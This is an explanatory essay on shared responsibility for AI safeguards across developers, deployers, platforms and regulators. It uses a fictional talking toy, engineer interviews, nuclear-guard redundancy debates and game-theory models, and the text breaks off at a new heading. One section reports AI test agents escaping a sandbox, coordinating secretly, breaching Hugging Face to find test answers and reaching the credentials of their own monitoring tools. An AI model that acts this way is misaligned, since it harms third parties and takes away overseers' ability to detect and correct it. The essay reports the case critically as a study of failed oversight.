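# Assuming another layer will catch it: how AI developers, deployers, platforms and regulators rely on each other's safeguards

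## Who can stop a harm between training and use

Products that use artificial intelligence usually pass through several organisations before they reach the public. One company trains a model, another builds a product on it, others sell or host that product, and public authorities supervise parts of the process. Each party can take measures against harm or leave them to somebody else. Such reliance is normal, as when a baker relies on the miller to keep metal out of the flour, but it becomes dangerous when a party counts on a check that nobody carries out or that could not catch the harm in question.

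An invented product shows where the checks could sit. A small company sells a plush fox that talks with young children. Speech software turns the child's voice into text, and the text travels over the internet to a large language model, a program that generates replies from patterns in vast amounts of writing. The toymaker did not train this model. It rents access from a much larger AI company. One evening a five-year-old tells the fox that her tummy hurts and asks whether the pink sweets in the bathroom cupboard would help. The sweets are her father's heart tablets. The fox replies that a few of them might make her feel better. (The fox is fictional, though real talking toys on rented models have given children unsafe answers too.)

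### The path of one answer

The model produces the reply, so the first chance to prevent it lies with the *developer*, the organisation that trains a model and decides how to release it. Its staff could have trained the model to tell any child who asks about swallowing something to fetch a grown-up. That training would be a *safeguard*, a specific measure that prevents, detects or limits a harm. But the text that reaches the model mentions sweets and a sore stomach, with no hint of heart tablets. It also gives no hint that the speaker is five years old, unless the toymaker has added a note about the speaker.

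The developer has another chance to stop a harm at its interface, through which customers' software sends text to the model and receives replies. There it can filter questions and answers, find out who its customers are, and close accounts. But the toy fox's traffic is one stream among many, and the account name may not reveal that it comes from a toy. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, observed that AI services typically make few checks, if any, on customers' identities or intentions.

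The toymaker is the *deployer*, the organisation that builds a product or service on a model and offers it to users. Unlike the developer, it knows that nearly everyone who talks to the fox is a small child. It can put that fact into the instructions that accompany each question, block medical topics, add its own filter and test the fox with families before launch. But it cannot inspect how the developer trained the model, and the developer may change the model after the toymaker has finished testing. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, warned British policymakers that small firms selling directly to customers may lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk. Such firms need information from their suppliers and a way to report problems up the supply chain to whoever can fix them.

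Parents buy the fox from an online shop and install its companion app from an app store. App stores, model hosts and social networks are *platforms*, services that host or distribute models, apps or their outputs. The shop and the app store can ask for test results, insist on an age rating and withdraw the product after complaints. They see the packaging, the declared features and the reviews, but they do not hear the conversations.

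The parent is best placed to watch the child and is the only one who can see what is in the cupboard. A parent can lock the tablets away, stay within earshot or switch the fox off, but cannot tell which model the fox uses or whether anyone tested it on questions about medicine. A parent in the next room may learn what the fox answered only after the child has acted on it.

Finally, the regulator can set requirements before sale, order a recall or impose a fine. It depends on company filings and reports from families, and a report about the pink tablets arrives after the harm has happened. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that retrospective supervision stops working as a way to manage risk once AI systems act without human approval.

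Each of these points is a *layer*: a party, or a mechanism that a party runs, that could stop a harm between a model's training and the person affected. One party may run several layers, as the developer does with its training and its filter. A *hand-off* happens when one party leaves a safety task to another, in writing or by silence. A written hand-off might be a clause in the developer's terms that requires customers to make their products suitable for children. The toymaker would make a silent one if it assumed, without asking, that the developer's filter covers medical advice to a five-year-old. The shop may assume that the toymaker ran tests, and the parent may assume that no shop would stock an untested toy. None of these assumptions is foolish, and several imperfect safeguards can together stop far more than one can alone, but nobody in the story has checked whether the assumptions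 are true.

The term "deployer" has two meanings. The European Union's AI Act calls the developer of an AI system its "provider" and uses "deployer" only for the party that puts the system to use. Reed and colleagues find this unhelpful because it leaves no separate word for the firms in the middle that adapt a model to a narrower purpose. They call those firms deployers, as in the fox example. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) notes that private use does not make anyone a deployer under the Act. A nursery that bought the fox for its playroom would therefore probably be a deployer under the Act, while the parent at home would not.

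The fox's supply chain is also short by industry standards. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 large model providers, searched public documents from November 2022 to October 2026, and found links among about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 once they dropped those that rarely appear. These links form a network, because a company may supply another in one deal and buy from it in the next. The map leaves out private contracts, so the real network is denser. Another firm could easily come between the fox's developer and the toymaker, adjusting the model for children's voices. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) treats such firms as a source of risk in their own right, because they can increase the danger, intentionally or not, by making a model more capable or by compromising its original safety features.

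### What engineers say about the next person

*Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) provides the closest evidence that professionals reason like the people in the fox story. It draws on interviews with 27 people with AI expertise, including machine learning engineers, research scientists, system integrators and project managers, in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. They included employees of eight companies, from small startups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers, as well as four university researchers and seven contributors to open-source projects. Most interviews lasted about an hour. The researchers analyzed the interviews as the study went on, writing memos and meeting weekly to discuss themes.

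Participants commonly acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they tended to see preventing it as someone else's job, and whose job they thought it was varied with their own position. People who made general-purpose tools felt furthest from any consequence. One compared himself to the maker of a machine that makes pipe, which a customer turns into gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun."

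An engineer who assembled machine translation demonstrations from existing parts left the task of preventing harm to people before and after him in the chain. He did not take full responsibility for the open-source framework because others had built it. He also did not check his translations for bias, because he expected the next engineer to know what bias was and believed that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Nearer to the end user, a technical lead at a firm that built virtual reality services for defence clients described the programme managers who dealt with customers as a buffer. His company was changing its procedures to keep him out of customer conversations, and he welcomed the change.

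From such accounts, Widder and Nafus concluded that engineers believed some responsible-AI work was the job of the next or previous person in the chain. Other work fell to low-status staff; one team had a contractor fill in its model card, the published account of a model's uses and limits. They trace much of this to modularity, the practice of splitting software into parts so that each engineer can work on one without knowing the details of the rest. Modularity is a sound way to write code, but it also lets every engineer treat harmful consequences as outside their own part.

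Hopkins and Klyman (2025), however, argue in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that AI supply chains lack the modularity and redundancies that would let people find, isolate and correct a failure. If both accounts are right, engineers divide up responsibility along boundaries that do not contain the faults.

Some participants in the study did act to prevent harm. One team had removed parts of its tooling that would have made it easy to turn face detection (is this a face?) into face recognition (whose face is it?). Another participant watched a client's footage of garment workers on fifteen-hour days and concluded that the client wanted to monitor their rest breaks. She and her colleagues put off work on the project until the client gave up. So people in the trade don't always assume that somebody else will act. The study's 27 interviews, with participants recruited partly through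 personal contacts, cannot establish how common that belief is or whether it made the products less safe. They do show that competent people hold it sincerely and not just as an excuse. The translation engineer, for example, began by apologising that his project was too simple to be of interest to research on ethics.

*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 16 people who build software on other organisations' models. Eight of them trusted the companies behind the models, data and services to have taken precautions against failure. One said that many people choose Meta's models, and then "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side". Fourteen of the 16 still tested their systems for failures, but only five mentioned studying information about the model at the outset.

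The same researchers surveyed 86 practitioners and examined 874 recorded AI incidents. Irresponsible or unintended use of the software received the lowest importance score of any concern in the survey, though still high at 4.21 out of 5, and it figured in 30.9 per cent of the incidents. The sample is small, and few participants built safety-critical systems. Still, the reliance on reputation is telling. A developer's good name is some evidence of care in general, but it gives the toymaker no information about pink tablets.

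### The accountability horizon

People make assumptions about other layers partly because they cannot observe them. Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of a party's view its *accountability horizon*. A company generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms those deal with. Past that point it may not know who is involved or where its data go. In the fox's case, the toymaker knows its model supplier but perhaps not the contractors who labelled the training data, and the developer may know the toymaker but not the shops, let alone the families.

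Even inside the horizon, assessing the fox's risks requires knowledge that is split between two parties. The developer understands how the model was made and its known weaknesses, while the toymaker knows who will talk to the fox and in what circumstances. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no party knows or controls enough of both to assess the risks reliably, so they doubt laws that rely on a single organisation to manage risk. Their argument is legal and conceptual rather than based on measurement, but Reed and colleagues reach much the same view three years later. They add that some risks arise only when components are combined. Suppose the child had said "tablets" and the speech software, which had rarely been used with small children, had written "sweets". The model's reply might be wrong for the child even if it passed every test the developer had devised and the speech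 software had an excellent record with adults.

Securities filings are indirect evidence that firms further from the model are less alert to its risks, or at least disclose less about them. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents to what the companies involved had told American investors beforehand. Companies that had provided the AI system had already disclosed that type of risk in 58 per cent of cases, compared with 24 per cent for companies that had only deployed it. Because filings are written for investors, a company may know about a risk without mentioning it there. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may fold AI into general warnings about product defects, which can miss how AI differs from other components, including that a provider can change it without notice.

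Some of the limits on what a company can see of the rest of the supply chain are its own choice. Cobbe and colleagues propose that developers ask customers what they are building, as banks must ask questions when they open an account. They also contend that large providers arrange their contracts to keep control over their technology while disclaiming responsibility for its use. In judging any hand-off, it matters whether a company could have found out more. A toymaker that has no way of seeing the developer's tests is in a different position from a developer that could identify a children's toy among its customers but has never tried.

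### The problem of many hands

A related difficulty is the "problem of many hands", which Thompson named in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it becomes hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Helen Nissenbaum extended the idea to computing in 1996, because organisations usually produce computer systems together and from components that others have made. Cobbe and colleagues argue that rented AI adds a further complication, because the supplier of a component keeps running and changing it inside the customer's product.

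Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which no individual is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. The case of the toy fox could be either. The developer may be responsible for the weak filter and the toymaker for the missing note about age, or each may have done what was customary, leaving nobody responsible for the poisoning.

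Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that the common defence "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" fails, because if it excuses one person it excuses all the others too, and no one is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other sufficient act.

That excuse concerns a wrong that others would have committed anyway. The toymaker who skips a test makes the more comfortable assumption that others will prevent the wrong. This assumption reduces care before a harm, whereas the problem of many hands makes blame hard to assign afterward, and either can occur without the other. If a contract makes the toymaker pay for every injury, a court knows who is liable, but the developer may still have the better filter and now has less reason to run it. If every party tested the fox thoroughly and a child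 was harmed anyway, blame might still be hard to assign, even though nobody had relied on anyone else's safeguards.

The separation is not complete, because people who expect blame to be spread widely have less to fear from skipping a check. Thompson similarly argues that blaming the wrong people weakens the incentives to act responsibly. He proposes that an organisation name particular people in advance to watch over its structure and correct its defects. They should be both independent and well informed, which is hard to combine because people usually learn how an organisation works through connections inside it. Within one organisation, somebody has the authority to appoint them. But the fox's developer, toymaker and shop are separate businesses, and none of them can appoint an overseer for the other two.

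## When it is reasonable to rely on another safeguard

No one oversees all three businesses, so the toymaker has to decide for itself how much to rely on the developer's filter and the shop's checks. It has to rely on them to some extent, but it can find out whether they exist and whether they would work for a toy that talks to five-year-olds.

### The argument for several safeguards

*Defence in depth* is the use of several safeguards so that a harm occurs only if all of them fail. It is useful because every safeguard fails sometimes. However well the developer trains its model, some child will ask a question that draws out a bad answer, and no filter recognises every bad answer. Several mediocre safeguards can protect better than one excellent one if each could stop the same harm alone and they tend to fail in different cases. A second filter that misses exactly what the first one misses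 adds nothing. An added safeguard must also not make the others much worse, and it must cost less than the harm it prevents. Under these conditions, using several safeguards often takes less money than perfecting one, since the last few errors of any filter tend to be the hardest to remove.

It is easy to count safeguards against different harms as if they all protected against the same one. The shop may check the toy fox for loose buttons, which protects children from choking but does nothing about medical advice. A company that lists five safeguards may have only two against the harm in question. Counting the relevant safeguards is easier than establishing that they fail in different cases and that adding one does not weaken the others.

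### Five conditions for relying on somebody else

The toymaker, which does not design the whole arrangement, has to decide whether it may do less about a harm because another party has a safeguard against it. Such reliance is *warranted* if the toymaker has evidence that the other safeguard exists, receives the information it needs, can work in time, is run by someone with reason to act, and does not fail together with the toymaker's own. The toymaker needs evidence of all five because a safeguard that lacks even one can be useless.

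The other safeguard may not exist. The developer's filter, for example, may cover only weapons and sexual content. The toymaker could find out whether it covers medicine by asking the developer in writing or by trying fifty medical questions, and would have to check again whenever the developer changed the filter.

Even a filter that covers medicine may lack the information it needs, for example if the child mentions only sweets. The regulator may have the facts and the power to recall the toy, but too late to protect the first child.

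*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) reports that around 2002, guards at some American nuclear power plants said they would probably run if terrorists attacked, because they thought themselves hopelessly outgunned. These guards knew the site and stood close to the gate, but they lacked a reason to act. A shop can lack one too, for more ordinary reasons. If it earns money on every toy fox it sells and loses nothing when one gives bad advice, it has little reason to withdraw a popular toy because of two worrying reviews.

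Safeguards can also fail together. Suppose the toymaker adds a filter but rents it from the same developer, which built it on the same model. A question that the model mishandles will then often get past the filter too, so the filter adds less protection than an independent one would.

The five conditions can each be met to a greater or lesser degree, and the evidence a party needs depends on what is at stake. The toymaker might reasonably take the developer's word for a filter on swear words, but it should test the filter that deals with swallowing things.

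Warranted reliance differs from division of labour, which only settles who does which task. The toymaker sews the fox and the developer trains the model, and neither does less to prevent any harm because of the other. Even when safety tasks are clearly divided, there may be no good reason to expect them to be done. A contract may make the toymaker responsible for keeping answers age-appropriate, and the toymaker may sign it, without anyone asking whether the toymaker has the staff to do the job.

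Passing the buck is worse than failing to ask. It means leaving a task to another party while knowing that they can't or won't do it, or while deliberately avoiding finding out. A developer's contract might, for example, make customers responsible for making their products suitable for children. If the developer also gives toymakers its test results and warns them before it changes the model, the clause is a sensible division of work. If the developer knows that its toy customers run no tests, and wants the clause only so that they take the blame, it is passing the buck. The wording could be the same in both cases, so the contract alone isn't enough to tell them apart. A better sign is how the developer responds when it learns that a customer has no safeguard. If it was relying on the customer in good faith, it will act, for example by turning on its own filter or closing the account.

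### How much three safeguards achieve

Suppose children ask the fox 1,000 dangerous questions. Three safeguards can block a bad answer: the model's training, the developer's filter and the toymaker's filter. Each misses 10 per cent of the questions, so one safeguard alone would let 100 bad answers through. If the three fail independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by another more likely, the chance that all three miss is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001, and only one bad answer in the thousand reaches a child.

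Now suppose that a fifth of each safeguard's misses happen because the speech software has turned "tablets" into "sweets". When several safeguards fail for the same reason, this is called a *common-cause failure*. Here it lets 2 per cent of the bad answers past all three safeguards. Each safeguard misses another 8 per cent for reasons of its own, but all three miss the same answer in only 0.08 × 0.08 × 0.08 of cases, or about 0.05 per cent. In total, about 2 per cent of the bad answers get through, which is 20 answers instead of one.

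The same calculation works for any number of safeguards. If each of *n* safeguards misses a share *m* of cases, and a fraction *b* of those misses has a common cause, the share of cases that all of them miss is roughly *bm* + ((1 − *b*)*m*)ⁿ. Adding safeguards reduces only the second term. In the example, a fourth filter would lower the joint rate from 2.05 to 2.00 per cent. Halving the share of misses with a common cause, from a fifth to a tenth, would instead lower it to 1.07 per cent. A toymaker with money for one improvement should fix the speech software before buying another filter.

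People may also take less care because other safeguards exist. If everyone relaxes until each of three safeguards misses 30 per cent of cases, and the misses are independent, 2.7 per cent of cases get past all three. That is 27 times the rate for three careful safeguards, but still much lower than the 10 per cent that one careful safeguard would miss alone. The three lose their advantage over that one only when each misses about 46 per cent, the cube root of 10 per cent.

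| Safeguards | Each one misses | All miss |
|---|---|---|
| One, careful | 10% | 10% |
| Three, independent | 10% | 0.1% |
| Three, a fifth of misses with a common cause | 10% | about 2% |
| Three, relaxed but independent | 30% | 2.7% |
| Three, relaxed, a fifth of misses with a common cause | 30% | about 7.4% |
| Three, independent, at break-even | about 46% | 10% |

Relaxation and a common cause together remove most of the benefit, and a common cause of that size lowers the break-even point from 46 to about 37 per cent. Extra safeguards still usually help, but far less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. The figures are invented and rest on the assumption that dangerous questions arrive more or less at random. A user determined to get a bad answer will look for questions that all three safeguards miss, so the average miss rate is a poor guide to how well the safeguards would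 work against that user.

### More guards at nuclear plants

How much people relax when they have another safeguard is an empirical question, and people argued about it in nuclear security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. American officials hurried to put more guards at nuclear facilities, and experts urged Congress to add still more. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that such efforts could increase the risk that officials wanted to reduce, through common-mode error, social shirking or overcompensation.

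He uses "common-mode error" to mean a fault that makes all the components fail at once. Institutional Investor recounts two of his examples. Adding two engines to an aircraft makes it less likely that every engine will stop, but either of the new engines could explode and bring the aircraft down. Likewise, each guard added to protect a person might be an infiltrator. In both examples the extra component adds a new danger, besides the risk that it fails along with the rest. The toymaker faces a version of this if it hires an outside firm to filter the fox's conversations. It gains a check on bad answers, but another company now holds recordings of small children and could leak them.

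Social shirking means that each guard watches less carefully because others are watching too. Researchers have studied this in games and experiments, not at real guard posts. Overcompensation means taking greater risks because one feels protected. The toymaker would be overcompensating if it had planned to keep the fox off medical subjects, then let it discuss them because there were now three filters.

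Bunn added in his reply that existing guards may tire from working longer hours, hurried recruitment may weaken background checks and training, and managers worried about profits may hold down pay. Interviews with guards and other sources gave some evidence that all of this was happening at some American plants after 2001. But he pointed out that none of it showed extra guards to be useless, let alone harmful, and that numbers could also make each guard more effective. Guards who expect to win are more likely to stand and fight, and a larger force can insist that two people are always present wherever one traitor could cause a catastrophe. If one of five defenders sides with three attackers, the other four are in serious trouble, whereas a force of twenty could probably cope.

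Much of the dispute is over how to calculate the effect of shirking. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards' chances of failure multiply as the filters' did, protection peaks at 84 per cent with two guards and falls to zero with six. Bunn instead assumed that each new guard leaves the others with 85 per cent of their previous effectiveness. Protection then rises to about 92 per cent with five guards and declines slowly after that. If each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by only 5 per cent, protection climbs to nearly 100 per cent and stays there past fifteen guards.

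Bunn thought multiplication more plausible, because many facilities employ large guard forces and people experienced in running them evidently do not expect a collapse at six guards. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because leaders have political reasons to be seen acting after a disaster, as Sagan had observed, and they would have those reasons even if the extra guards achieved little. Still, Bunn was right that no public data existed on the strength of any of these effects, and without such data there is little reason to think either curve describes a real plant.

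He suggested getting some from exercises. American nuclear facilities already held mock attacks in which both sides carried a more sophisticated version of laser-tag weapons, and these could show how guard forces of different sizes performed. But the guards know when a test is taking place, which makes them less likely to shirk during it. AI companies can more easily run tests without warning. The toymaker can send the developer's filter a hundred disguised medical questions without telling the developer's staff.

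Bunn also objected to discussing "effectiveness" without naming the threat, since guards who could easily defeat three attackers may be helpless against ten. American nuclear regulators deal with this by setting a "design basis threat", the size and skill of attack that a facility must be able to defeat. The miss rates in the fox example have the same weakness. A filter that misses 10 per cent of dangerous questions from curious five-year-olds may miss far more from a teenage brother who is trying to make the fox say something awful. A developer that quotes a miss rate should say whose questions it used in the test.

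Four years later, Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built Sagan's hypotheses into a computer simulation of a simple security system and added guards to it. The results supported two of the three hypotheses. Common-mode error made the system backfire. Shirking made it inefficient and aggravated the effect of common-mode error. Overcompensation did not cause a backfire by itself, but however strong the attackers were at the start, it brought the system to a critical state in which a common-mode error could easily do damage. The dangers therefore compound one another, much as they do in the table, where a common cause does far more harm once everyone has relaxed. Because the simulation only works out what follows from Sagan's hypotheses, it cannot show how often real guards behave as he feared.

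The analogy between guards and filters has limits, because a filter works the same whether or not there is another behind it. But people decide how much to spend on each filter, how strictly to set it and whether to read its alerts, and they can shirk.

### OpenAI's test agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as *agents*, systems that use a model and tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents ran in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to be isolated from the internet, but some got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they ran their own code on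 41 of the platform's servers. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that Hugging Face found they had accessed five customer datasets.

OpenAI had strong safeguards for its public products but did not use them in this test. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had left them off intentionally to measure what the models could do at full strength. This makes sense for a filter, because a filter that stops a model from hacking also hides how well it can hack. But it does not explain why OpenAI also ran these evaluations without its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning and alert staff to trouble. These monitors can watch a test without blocking the model's work, and OpenAI already used them on many of its training runs and on most of its internal coding agents.

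OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the monitoring system it used after the incident would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That system may be better than the one it had in July. OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software.

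With the other safeguards off, much depended on the sandbox. OpenAI had tested it, so the company had evidence that it existed and worked. But those tests had not prepared the sandbox for agents as capable and persistent as these. Bunn warned of this mistake when he objected to speaking of a safeguard's "effectiveness" without naming the attacker.

Information inside OpenAI about the danger did not reach the people who needed it. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed agents on the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not know that the board existed or how much it mattered, and evaluations resumed after repairs. OpenAI's staff could in principle have asked each other in person, whereas the fox's developer and toymaker would have had to ask between two companies linked by a contract.

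An alarm on 27 June gave OpenAI a chance to act in time. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents that were using the message board to move through the network. The safeguard worked up to that point, but Axios reported that the on-call staff then decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI has since changed the default for its most severe alerts, so that staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

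The agents' communication also undermined independence. They were supposed to work separately, but they shared what they found, so a weakness that one discovered became available to others in different test runs. A sandbox that could contain each agent alone might not contain all of them together. The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. So once they had escaped containment, detection was at risk too. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that each security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls to prevent, detect and limit an attack.

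In the end, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion into its own systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes how software that uses AI to sort security signals flagged the attack, and how staff closed the way in and rebuilt the affected machines. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI yet knew whose agents had carried out the attack. After learning of the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were affected.

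Two days later, on 19 July, unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems triggered its own alarm. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, Hugging Face said that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. The two companies did not see that they might be investigating the same incident until then, nine days after the break-in had begun. OpenAI had never chosen to rely on Hugging Face, but after OpenAI's own safeguards failed, the last safeguard on its experiment was Hugging Face's security team, which did not know about the experiment.

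Hugging Face's team first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which meant submitting large amounts of real attack code. The providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one anyone can download and run), on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. Hugging Face stressed that it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models. Still, the case clearly shows that a safeguard can lack the information it needs, and that one party's protection can make another's harder to operate. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access to its models' cybersecurity abilities.

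### What California alleges

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges in its opening pages that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes protections when it trains and experiments with its models. It also alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that the company "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

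OpenAI agrees that it left safeguards off, and it has written that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. In a lawsuit, Bonta blames a culture that puts growth before safety and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it watched its experiments. According to Xinhua, he also alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack, and that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If the figure of 80 is right and enough of those incidents came before July, it bears directly on whether OpenAI was justified in relying on its sandbox, because a company can't reasonably keep trusting a safeguard it has seen fail many times.

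The parties' accounts also differ on how OpenAI found out. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's published account, its own alarm came first, on 19 July, and the connection to Hugging Face came a day later. The difference matters for judging OpenAI's monitoring, but less than it may seem, because in both versions OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked someone else only after the victim had dealt with the attack.

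OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and to its strengthened safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release, which supports the claim that other developers have the same problem. But a common practice can still be unsafe. If the leading developers all test their most capable models with similar protections removed and rely on similar sandboxes to contain them, the same weakness could defeat several sandboxes at once, and the outsiders whose systems the models reach would again be the last with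 a chance to stop them.

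## Why a party does less when others share the duty

A laboratory could test the toy fox on medical questions before it goes on sale, and one good test would protect the developer, the toymaker and the shop. Suppose the test costs £10,000 and any of the three could order it. If nobody does, each can expect to lose £100,000 in sales and legal fees. Each would rather pay for the test than see an untested fox on sale, but would prefer that one of the others paid. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann named this kind of situation the *volunteer's dilemma*.

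### One check that protects everyone

If the companies do not talk to each other, each has to guess what the others will do. Game theorists look for an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no party could do better by changing its own choice alone. Let *c* be the cost of the check, *L* the loss to each party if nobody checks, and *n* the number of parties, and suppose that each party abstains with the same probability *q*. A party that checks pays *c*. A party that abstains loses *L* only if the other *n* − 1 parties abstain as well, so its expected loss is *L* × *q*^(*n* − 1). If everyone else were sure to check, abstaining would be cheaper, and if everyone else were sure to abstain, checking would be. In equilibrium the two options cost the same, which gives

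*q* = (*c*/*L*)^(1/(*n* − 1)).

The check goes undone when all *n* parties abstain. The probability of that is *q*ⁿ, or (*c*/*L*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

In the fox's case *c*/*L* is 0.1. With two parties, each abstains 10 per cent of the time and nobody checks in 1 per cent of cases. With three, each abstains 32 per cent of the time and nobody checks in 3.2 per cent of cases. That share rises to 5.6 per cent with five parties and approaches 10 per cent with very many. A company that knew only it could order the test would always do so, because the test costs £10,000 and the loss would be £100,000.

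The arrangement also wastes money. Five parties order 2.2 tests on average, although one is enough, and sometimes they order none. Checking and abstaining have the same expected cost in equilibrium, so each party's expected cost is still £10,000, the same as if it had sole responsibility.

In better equilibria, one party always tests and the others never do, so the test always happens and costs £10,000 in total. But any of the companies could be the one that tests, so they need a way to settle who does, such as a contract, a custom or a law. Assigning the test in writing can therefore make a product safer even if it adds no new safeguard.

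Companies don't decide at random whether to run safety tests, but the shop cannot tell whether this toymaker is a careful one, so it has to treat the toymaker's test as a matter of probability. The formula is less plausible when the parties have different amounts at stake. Suppose that only the toymaker and the shop could order the test, and that the toymaker stands to lose £100,000 and the shop £20,000. The toymaker is indifferent between testing and not testing only if the shop skips the test 10 per cent of the time, and the shop is indifferent only if the toymaker skips it half the time. The company with more to lose would then test less often. It seems more likely that everybody expects the toymaker to test, and that the shop does nothing.

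Sharing can also mean that no one runs a worthwhile test. If each of the three companies stood to lose only £8,000, none would pay £10,000 for the test, although together they would lose £24,000. The companies leave the child's own loss out of this calculation unless the law or their customers make them lose money over it.

### When effort comes in degrees

In the volunteer's dilemma, a party either checks or does not, but a real guard or reviewer can be more or less attentive. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) models a team whose members each watch a system for errors. If all of them miss an error, the system crashes and every member incurs a penalty. Each member chooses a miss rate, and a lower rate takes more effort. Cheng proved that each member's miss rate rises with every person who joins, because colleagues make a crash less likely and extra attention less worthwhile.

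Whether the whole team then misses more errors depends on how quickly extra attention becomes harder to give. By Cheng's condition, a larger team is safer only if the "elasticity" of the marginal cost of monitoring exceeds one, meaning that each further halving of a person's miss rate takes more effort than the halving before it. Suppose a lone guard misses 4 per cent of errors. If every halving took the same effort, two guards would relax until each missed 20 per cent, and three until each missed 34 per cent. Either team would still miss 4 per cent of errors, the same as the lone guard.

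If instead each halving of the miss rate takes twice as much effort as the last, two guards each miss about 12 per cent of errors and together miss 1.4 per cent. Three guards each miss 20 per cent and together miss 0.8 per cent. That improves on the lone guard's 4 per cent, but three guards as careful as the lone guard would together miss fewer than one error in 10,000. Cheng wrote the paper in support of Sagan's warning about shirking, and the condition shows when that warning applies. The last few errors are the hardest to remove from AI filters, so the effort probably rises in this way for them, and an extra filter should still help.

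*Free riding* means contributing less to a shared good because you expect others to supply it. Parties in a supply chain differ in how much they stand to lose and in how much money and effort it takes them to be careful. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, allowed for such differences and showed that the outcome depends on how the parties' separate efforts combine.

Sometimes safety depends only on the total effort, such as the hours spent testing the fox. Suppose the toymaker would find 100 hours worthwhile and the developer 60. The toymaker then does all 100 and the developer does none, because the fox already has more testing than the developer would pay for. Varian showed that the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does everything. The total is still too low, because the toymaker counts only its own losses. The work may also fall to the less efficient party.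 The developer might be able to test at half the toymaker's cost per hour and still leave the testing to the toymaker, because the developer has much less to lose. The result is the same where only the best effort counts, for example if one strong filter makes all the weaker ones irrelevant.

Other protections are only as good as the weakest link. The speech company, the developer and the toymaker may all store recordings of children, and whichever guards them worst determines how easily they leak. A careful partner can't make up for a careless one here. Reliability falls to the level that suits the party with the least to gain from care, since the others gain nothing by exceeding it. Varian found that when the parties' costs differ, adding parties makes a system more reliable if their efforts add up and less reliable if it depends on the weakest link. A longer supply chain could therefore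 improve the fox's testing but worsen its privacy.

The order in which the parties act also matters. If the toymaker had to act before the developer, it could do nothing and let the developer do the 60 hours that the developer wants for its own sake. The toymaker might well prefer 60 hours of the developer's work to 100 hours of its own. Varian proved that where efforts add up, acting in sequence never gives more reliability than acting at the same time, and he advised that the party with the lower ratio of benefit to cost should go first. In AI the developer has to go first, because a model must exist before anyone can build on it. A developer with more at stake than its customers could therefore leave the testing to them and end up with less of it.

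Varian also worked out which penalties would correct these failures. When reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, fining the party that can prevent failure most cheaply is enough, provided the fine equals the others' losses. When reliability depends on the party that does the least, every party has to do its share, so a court must set a standard of care and make whoever falls short of it pay.

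### Two nurses and one dose

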